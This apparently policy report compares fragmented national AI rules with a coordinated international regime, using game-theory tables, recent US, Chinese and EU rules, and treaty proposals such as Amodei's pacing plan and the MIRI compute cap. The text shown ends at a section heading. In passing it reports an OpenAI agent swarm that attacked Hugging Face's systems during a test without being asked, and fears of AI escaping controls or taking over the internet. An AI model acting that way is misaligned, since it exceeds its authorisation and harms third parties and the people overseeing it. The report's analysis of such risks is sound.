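# National AI rules or a coordinated international regime: growth, catastrophic risk and why states leave agreements

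## The two arrangements and where AI rules stand at the end of 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China, develop these systems, and people use them almost everywhere. Governments disagree about who should write the rules. Each state can regulate AI under its own laws and compete with the others, or a group of states can accept common rules and let one another check compliance. States have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, trade and pollution, and their choices have varied by field.

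In a fragmented regime, each state sets and enforces its own AI rules, in competition with the others and with no binding common limit. In a coordinated regime, states accept common AI rules or limits and a way to check that everyone follows them. These are two ends of a scale, and most real arrangements fall between them. Two governments that warn each other about accidents are still near the fragmented end. They move further from it if they also test new models by the same methods, though each still decides alone what to do about a bad result. To reach the coordinated end, states need both a limit that binds all of them and a way for each to find out whether another has broken it.

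The terms "fragmented" and "coordinated" describe whether states are obliged to follow common rules, not how strict the rules are. A country can have strict AI laws and still belong to a fragmented regime if nothing obliges its rivals to adopt similar ones. States could also coordinate on rules too weak to affect any company.

This report compares the two arrangements on three tests. Growth is how much AI adds to output and incomes. Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, here a catastrophe that strikes many countries or everyone. Stability is whether the states in an arrangement would keep choosing it as their circumstances change. Rules that lower tail risk may reduce growth somewhat, and a regime that does well on both achieves little if its members leave after two years. Stability also matters for the fragmented arrangement, since competing states may become alarmed enough by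 the competition to negotiate.

### Why states that want restraint may still race

The terms used to discuss stability come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Defection means breaking an agreement, either by cheating while still a member or by withdrawing. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each member prefers to keep even without a higher authority to compel it. No world government can fine a great power, so an AI agreement between great powers has to be largely self-enforcing, which means compliance must be an equilibrium.

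Two hypothetical states each choose between racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible, and pacing, which means developing it only as fast as safety measures advance. The best-known model of their problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The numbers below are invented for illustration. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to State A and the second is its value to State B.

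| Prisoner's dilemma (invented numbers) | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B paces, State A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing, because racing wins it a lead. If State B races, State A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing, because pacing leaves it behind and still exposed to whatever State B builds. Racing is better for State A in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for State B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pacing together. A treaty alone doesn't change this, because each signatory still gains 2 by breaking it while the other keeps it.

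Much of the argument depends on the 5 in that table, which assumes that a state that rushes to build an AI system loses less from anything that goes wrong than it gains from its lead. But a catastrophe that strikes everyone would strike the lone racer too. If this danger lowers the value of racing alone by 3 and every other number stays the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after an example in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Rousseau described hunters who can catch a deer if all of them hold their positions, though any one of them can slip away and catch a hare.

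| Stag hunt (invented numbers) | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A now does better by pacing if State B paces (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if State B races (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both states pace and one in which both race, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be State A's estimate of the chance that State B will pace. Pacing is then worth 3*p* to State A, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. State A therefore does better by pacing when *p* is above one half.

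That threshold rises the more a state fears falling behind. If a state that paces alone ends up with −2 instead of 0, pacing is worth 5*p* − 2 and beats racing only when *p* is above three quarters. So two governments that both want to slow down can keep racing because neither is sure enough that the other will slow down too.

The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs by penalising the state that races or rewarding the state that paces. In the stag hunt, good information may be enough, since each state wants to pace once it believes the other will. A government will see the stag hunt in the second table if it thinks the tail risk is large, and the prisoner's dilemma in the first table if it thinks the risk is small. One cautious government cannot prevent a race alone. If State A sees the prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever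 State B does, and State B's best reply is to race too, even if it sees the stag hunt.

Both tables leave a lot out. They treat the two states as equals, but in practice one is the leader, the state with the most capable AI, and the other is a lagging state that might catch up. They give each state only one move. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although private companies build most frontier AI and governments know only part of what those companies are doing.

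### Rules that stop at the border

Among the large powers, the European Union has the most complete binding law. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Bans on a short list of practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour, have applied since February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring come later. Among general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" carry the heaviest duties. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The maker of a model above that threshold must test it adversarially, assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the Union, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15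 million, whichever is higher.

The Act applies to foreign companies, such as American or Chinese developers, only if they offer a model in the European Union. It does not cover models they keep at home for their own use or their government's. Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The main federal instrument in the United States is a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed with the White House in September 2026. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the companies have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will form internal teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They are to settle minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The controls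 should also stop models from getting into digital systems unexpectedly, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, which draws on Reuters.

Mediafax reports that the companies agreed that an independent committee of each board would meet by the end of January to review compliance, while Folha de Pernambuco reports that they agreed only to try to do this. The difference has no legal consequence because the accord is voluntary. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House.

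China regulates AI by type of service. It has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since 2022 and on synthetic media since January 2023. The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a duty to label AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Under the Interim Measures, a company whose public chatbot could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These rules are enforceable, and Chinese companies take them seriously. But they apply only to services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that a company has not offered to the public. The Interim Measures therefore do not cover a Beijing laboratory that trains a very capable model and keeps it in-house, much as the EU's Act does not cover an American laboratory that does the same.

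China also promotes an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The UN General Assembly created two more in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of forty experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss it. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Neither UN body can give orders to states or companies, but they can supply a shared account of the facts. States would need that account before they could agree on a limit, and it would be useful even if they never agreed.

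These binding rules apply to companies, each within a single market. None is a promise by one government to another about how fast or how far it will develop AI. By the definitions above, the world is therefore close to the fragmented end of the scale, though the rules are much stricter in some places than in others.

### One chatbot and many governments

An episode from early 2026 gives an idea of how such a system works under pressure. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began posting photographs of women and asking Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, to undress them. Grok produced the pictures, including some of children, and they spread publicly on X.

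Governments responded separately, each under its existing laws. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it had done. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission began formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, rather than the AI Act. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris.

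X had meanwhile restricted the image tool to paying users, and in mid-January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. As part of that change, X blocked Grok from generating some such images only where they were illegal, so the same request could succeed in one country and fail in another.

A defender of the fragmented regime could point out that nobody had to wait for a treaty. Indonesia acted about two weeks after the pictures began to spread, different governments tried different tools, and the company changed its product within the month. But authorities duplicated work, with half a dozen of them examining the same software under different laws, and people's protection depended on where they lived.

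The Grok case is a poor guide to tail risk, though. Everyone could see the harm, it came in many separate incidents, and a country that blocked Grok reduced the harm to its own citizens. A catastrophe that begins with one country's system and spreads across borders has none of those features. A country that had banned the system from its own market would still suffer the consequences and would have had no say in the precautions.

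### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Coordination on that kind of danger depends mostly on the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Before 2026 they had agreed on one narrow point, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping declared this in Lima in November 2024. It was the first time China had made the statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

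Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. A fourth meeting was likely at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The Washington summit produced the most definite result so far. Both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI that would meet in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Some have likened the channel to the "red telephone", the popular name for the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each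 side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump also made clear that he meant to give up little. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He estimated that it was at least a year ahead of China, and for that reason he did not want to open its work to the Chinese. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He was reasoning as if the first of the two tables applied, with its large prize for racing.

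His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more like someone in the second. He said in New York on 10 November that the new dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would go further than a hotline, through which each government learns of the other's accidents only if the other chooses to call. A hotline reveals almost nothing about whether the other side is racing, and in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on that.

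It is harder to establish what happened in Shenzhen because the accounts differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the two presidents had agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That phrase became associated with the summit, but a brief item on a financial news site is weak evidence for it. Trump's own words are better documented. At the White House the next day, he announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when they would be negotiated. The announcement was still a change of tone for Trump, who had long maintained that regulation would help China win.

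The second result, as Bessent described it to CNBC on 20 November, is that the presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Judging from the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, his wording varied. At one point he said humans would take part in "any military decisions", and at others he limited the rule to "major" actions or operations. Armies already use AI to pick out objects in drone footage and to sift intelligence. A rule about any military decision would apply to that daily work, but a rule about major operations might not apply to any of it.

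Chinese accounts were more guarded. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the foreign ministry's record of the meeting used similar terms and did not mention limits on military systems. The same article noted that Bessent had not said whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* observed that the White House had not yet released its own record. The only public source for the specifically military promise is therefore an interview with one American official.

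None of this legally binds either government. No treaty text has appeared, and neither side has publicly explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two countries also continued to compete. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

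A promise between two presidents can matter in itself, and arms control has often begun with vague declarations. The move from nuclear weapons in 2024 to military operations in general in 2026 would be real progress if Bessent described it correctly. But a self-enforcing agreement would have to survive a change of president, and this understanding seems to depend heavily on the two people who reached it. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's party had lost both chambers of Congress two weeks earlier, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver what he promised.

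### The call for a global body

Other governments have asked for much more. On 21 September 2026, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published a joint appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Days earlier, several technology executives had called for slower development, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who proposed pacing frontier AI development. The appeal's 22 signatories come from twenty countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

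They want AI to remain under human direction and control. They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to do the job. They ask governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their boldest request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

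An institution of that kind would provide verification, the half of a coordinated regime that the US-China talks have barely touched. The signatories were cautious about the other half, limits on development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they did not ask for a slowdown, and they named no limit that an inspector could enforce. They also insisted that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, which matters a good deal to states without frontier companies of their own.

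The appeal creates no agency and no legal duty, and it leaves the capability thresholds for later negotiation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The more serious weakness is that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. An inspectorate that cannot enter American or Chinese laboratories would miss most of what it was set up to inspect. Other leaders can still sign, but Trump gave little sign of wanting to when he spoke at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. He opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he announced guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible if he would accept limits he agrees with Xi but refuse any set by a wider body, though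 with so little on paper it is hard to be confident that he has a settled position.

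## Deciding which coordinated regime to compare

A coordinated regime could mean anything from a hotline with duties attached to a worldwide ban on training larger models. The hotline would barely slow growth but would remove only a small part of the tail risk, while the ban might remove far more of the risk but could slow growth a great deal. Supporters of coordination can easily assume the ban's safety benefits and the hotline's small effect on growth, and opponents can assume the ban's harm to growth and the hotline's small safety benefit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly complained that "pacing" had become popular in Washington and San Francisco before anyone had settled what it meant.

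Anyone judging coordination therefore has to say which agreement they mean. Agreements differ mainly in who joins, what members limit, who checks compliance, what violators face and what lagging states receive. The four forms below are ordered from mildest to strictest.

### Warning channels

In a warning channel, governments promise only to tell each other when something goes wrong. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is one, and the "joint guardrails" Trump mentioned after Shenzhen may be little more. Neither government limits what its companies build, and nobody checks whether either has reported everything. A government that hides an accident loses some trust if the truth comes out. A lagging state benefits from early notice of a failure that might reach its own networks.

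States can turn such a promise into a legal duty. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, they adopted a convention that obliges its members to report nuclear accidents likely to send radioactive material across a border. A government that stays silent about a reactor accident runs a real risk of being found out, since Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout before the Soviet government admitted the accident. But an AI system that escapes its controls inside a company's data centre may leave no trace abroad. A warning channel is the least that states might agree on, and it falls short of a coordinated regime.

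### Common standards enforced through market access

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a firmer scheme called jurisdictional certification. States would set up an International AI Organization to write minimum standards for how governments oversee AI developers. The organization would audit governments and certify the jurisdictions that met the standards, but it would not inspect companies itself.

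The penalties are trade restrictions. Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could also refuse to export specialised chips to it. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so that each new member would shrink the market open to non-members. A lagging state that met the standards would gain access to customers and chips. Aviation and finance offer precedents. The United States restricts airlines from countries whose regulators fall below international safety standards. An intergovernmental task force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere become warier of them.

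Certifying governments has an advantage over certifying products, because a company can avoid a product rule by keeping its model at home, as foreign developers can under the EU's AI Act. If certification required a government to supervise development as well as sales, it would also cover models that are never released. It would still exclude military AI, since Trager and colleagues limited the scheme to civilian uses.

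It is much less clear that the trade penalty would work against the countries that matter most. A small exporter shut out of Europe, Japan and India would suffer at once. But if those markets refused every product made with American AI, their own companies would lose much of the software they use. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr are more hopeful. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they urged countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. They wanted an agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. By their count, more than thirty political leaders had endorsed the call for an international AI agency. Their version applies to companies, not governments, so it could begin without a new organisation, but it would have less effect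 on models that nobody offers for sale.

### A coalition that later widens

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to start with the companies and countries most likely to agree. Two developments had persuaded him that AI companies had to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

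His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Training would continue throughout, at a pace that left time for safety work.

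Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, and it did so without waiting for anyone else. The other steps would bind competitors, and Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argued that in any other industry people would call such an arrangement a cartel. The companies could agree, for example, that a model able to break into software at a certain success rate must pass specified safety checks before they develop it further. They could also cap computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Such agreements may be illegal in the United States. Courts there treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and a safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal. Amodei acknowledged that the companies would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

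At the end of November, Amodei (2026) moved further towards legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements, including testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits" on self-improvement. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, which drew on Reuters, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are short, but they are more definite than anything governments have promised one another.

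The evaluators may not be independent. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, but The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out that a public authority employs bank supervisors, whereas the AI company invites and contracts its own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic was paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A law could fix this by making evaluators answer to a regulator.

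Checks on China would be harder. Amodei described four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. He modelled one of the higher levels, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, on SALT, the US-Soviet talks that capped missile launchers in 1972. The New Indian Express pointed out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

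How a lagging state is treated depends on whose side it is on. According to The Decoder, Amodei proposed in an earlier essay that democracies share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in the September plan he supported keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, along with measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). China would thus receive very little until a wider agreement existed. The New Indian Express argued that India would also gain little, because whatever slows China slows every other country trying to catch up.

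Amodei needs those controls because a coalition that slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead. Suppose it leads its nearest rival by *L* years of progress, and both have been moving at the same speed. If the coalition slows to a fraction *s* of that speed while the rival carries on as before, the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* years each year, so the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) years. By then the coalition has given up (1 − *s*) × *L*/(1 − *s*) = *L* years of progress, which is the time it has gained. With an invented lead of one year and a coalition at half speed, the rival catches up after two years and the coalition has gained one. Slowing down more would gain the same year sooner. To gain more than that, the coalition needs the rival to slow down too, which export controls are meant to achieve.

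Amodei thought that even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Trump estimated the American lead at a year or more, which would just cover one extra year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thought an international deal was probably necessary. The choice between a coalition and a global agreement therefore depends largely on how long safety research will take, which nobody knows.

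The Toda Peace Institute had a different reason for wanting a wider body. It argued that if the danger is as large as Amodei says, the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems needs legitimacy beyond one group of democracies. It proposed a UN process on verification, with a central role for the states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. Anthropic, by contrast, has argued that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America first defends its lead in computing power. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest so far. Trump rejected the plan and Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

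### A binding cap with inspections

The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to postpone superintelligence until it is safe to build, possibly for decades.

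The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powers, and nearly every other state would join. The main limits apply to the total number of operations used to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, neither is necessary.

The ban would begin at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. It would cover models that were slightly behind the frontier in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Members could change the thresholds later. Because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same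 computation, the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

Verification depends on finding the chips. Members would trace existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and let inspectors check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a common Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

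Rough arithmetic shows how the chip rule supports the training limits. An H100 running at half its peak speed, with low-precision numbers, performs about 10^15 operations a second. A legal cluster of sixteen could therefore break the approval rule, set at 10^22 operations, in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A hidden cluster of a thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in under two weeks, so the ban depends on finding large clusters.

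A state that breaks the rules or refuses to join could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies, and members could disrupt its AI project if necessary. States that join would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The draft also includes an article on withdrawal.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections might expose secrets. They also admit that the political will does not exist, and they sketch a way to reach the full agreement in stages. They want nearly every country to join because those outside could catch up, a problem that also limits a coalition. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, and that someone else would probably catch up a couple of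 years into a pause by both countries.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario of an AI race, has proposed a slowdown with an end date. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. When *AI 2040* was released in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group did not think people could prevent superintelligence altogether, only slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

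China is a founding member under both Plan A and the MIRI draft, but only a possible later entrant in Amodei's plan. Plan A and the MIRI draft differ mainly in how the restraint ends. Members aim for a date under Plan A, while under the MIRI draft they wait until superintelligence is safe, however long that takes. This difference also affects cheating, because a secret project with modest resources may stay behind the legal frontier if legal development continues slowly, but could end up in front if everyone else has stopped. But slow development uses up the time in which researchers might solve the safety problem.

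Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, would accept either deal. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China it was serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

| Form | Who joins | What they limit | Who checks | What a violator faces | What a lagging state receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
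| Warning channel | Two or more governments | Nothing | Nobody | Loss of trust | Early notice of accidents |
| Standards through market access | States that meet common standards | Unsafe civilian AI | An international body that audits governments | Loss of markets and chips | Access to both once certified |
| Widening coalition | Democracies, then perhaps China | Speed of frontier development | Evaluators inside companies; checks on China undecided | Legal penalties if governments enact them | Shared supply chains for allies; export controls for China |
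| Binding cap | The United States and China, then nearly all states | Training above 10^24 operations, large unmonitored clusters, some research | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Sanctions, loss of chips, disruption of its project | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

### One central body or many

Whichever limits states choose, they also have to decide whether one organisation should administer them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, studied this question using the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements. They use "fragmentation" to mean that several international bodies cover the same subject, so a coordinated regime could still be fragmented in their sense.

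The first argument for a single body is its authority. Under the World Trade Organization, equal treatment of members became a basic rule of trade, and the organisation grew so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental agreements have no comparable body over them and have sometimes worked against each other. For decades, members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. They did not agree to phase these down until the Kigali Amendment, nearly thirty years after signing the protocol.

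One body is also cheaper to run and to attend. Separate organisations each need a secretariat and machine learning experts, who are scarce, and a poor country may be unable to send delegates to every meeting. This matters especially for lagging states, because a state that can't afford to attend has little influence over the rules.

The first objection is that negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be slow because a few states have much larger stakes than the rest and companies know more than governments do. Both conditions still hold in 2026, and developers would release several generations of AI models during a 91-month negotiation.

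A central body also gives companies a single place to lobby, though powerful interests have the staff to attend many smaller forums too. Its rules may be hard to change once they are out of date, and a failing body can block better institutions. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and expiry clauses. These would help with outdated rules, but each renegotiation also gives a dissatisfied member a chance to ask for more.

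The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules may be the most serious difficulty. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate, but the United States later left anyway, leaving the other members with the weaker terms. An AI body could likewise dilute its limits to attract the United States or China and then lose them, but without them it would have little AI development to limit. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed single body covering a coherent set of issues could be valuable, but that a badly designed one could be worse than having many bodies.

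The political economist Elinor Ostrom made a more positive case for many overlapping arrangements. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, regions and countries need not wait for a global treaty. They can act at several levels at once, learn from one another's experiments and build the trust that a larger agreement needs. Cihon and colleagues cite the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate as an example, through which the United States and others made voluntary commitments outside the Kyoto Protocol. An AI equivalent might combine shared testing methods, market rules among middle powers and a US-China incident channel, and the failure of one would not cause the others to fail.

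The analogy with climate is weaker for tail risk. A city that cuts its emissions helps a little whatever other cities do, because emissions add up. But a single dangerous system could cause a global catastrophe even if every other developer had been careful. Local arrangements can spread good testing practice and reduce many everyday harms, but they can't replace a limit that includes the United States and China. Those two countries could agree on one without creating a world agency.

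The US government has refused a world agency more firmly than any other kind of coordinated regime. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that progress depends on the independence and sovereignty of nations, not on bureaucratic management, and that heavy regulation would stifle innovation, concentrate power and make tyranny more likely. He also called the preoccupation with existential risk an ideological fixation that hinders progress.

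These reasons count more against some forms of coordination than others. The sovereignty objection is strongest against a UN agency with power over American companies. It is weaker against jurisdictional certification, under which each state writes its own laws, or a council in which the United States holds one of the two founding seats. The worry about innovation applies to any strict limit, whoever administers it. A government that thinks the catastrophic danger is small has little reason to accept any of the stricter forms. Yet the administration supported at least one form of international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part.

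## Estimating growth under each arrangement

Kratsios's warning that heavy regulation would stifle innovation is partly a claim about growth. No published study seems to estimate growth under the two arrangements directly. Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, remarked that there was little economic analysis of slowing the development and adoption of AI. Economists have estimated parts of the problem, such as the cost of splitting high-tech trade and the value of AI that can work without people. These estimates come from different models of different economies, so they cannot simply be added together, but they help show which effects are likely to be large.

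Economists disagree about how much growth is at stake. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compared Daron Acemoglu's projection, a rise in US productivity of 0.71% over ten years, with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. If Acemoglu is right, AI would add very little growth, so an agreement to slow it would sacrifice very little. Such an agreement would seriously reduce growth only if AI turns out to be far more powerful than he expects. Most people who fear a catastrophe also believe it will be.

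### Where each regime gains and loses

Rules affect growth in several ways, some of which favour fragmentation and others coordination. In the table, a plus means the regime tends to raise growth, and a minus means it tends to lower it.

| Channel | Fragmented regime | Coordinated regime |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | − Companies must meet many sets of rules | + One set of rules, if it replaces the national ones |
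| Trade and scale | − Companies may need a different product for each market | + Members open their markets to one another |
| Supply chains | − Rival blocs build their own chips and components | + or −, depending on whether members lift export controls |
| Frontier investment | + Rivals spend heavily to keep up | − Limits may slow new models |
| Testing of rules | + Countries can try different rules and copy what works | − A bad rule applies everywhere |
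| Competition among companies | + or −: newcomers can pick a friendlier country, but many sets of rules favour large companies | − Licences and caps may protect incumbents |

The strongest argument for fragmentation is probably that it increases investment. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to approve data centres quickly and pay for chip factories. But nobody has measured how much of today's spending comes from that fear and how much from the hope of profit. Some of the spending is also duplicated, since rival companies train similar models to do similar work.

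Strict limits could protect incumbents. Under the MIRI draft treaty, a company that had already trained a model above the legal limit could keep selling it, but no newcomer could legally train a competing model at the same scale.

### What split markets cost

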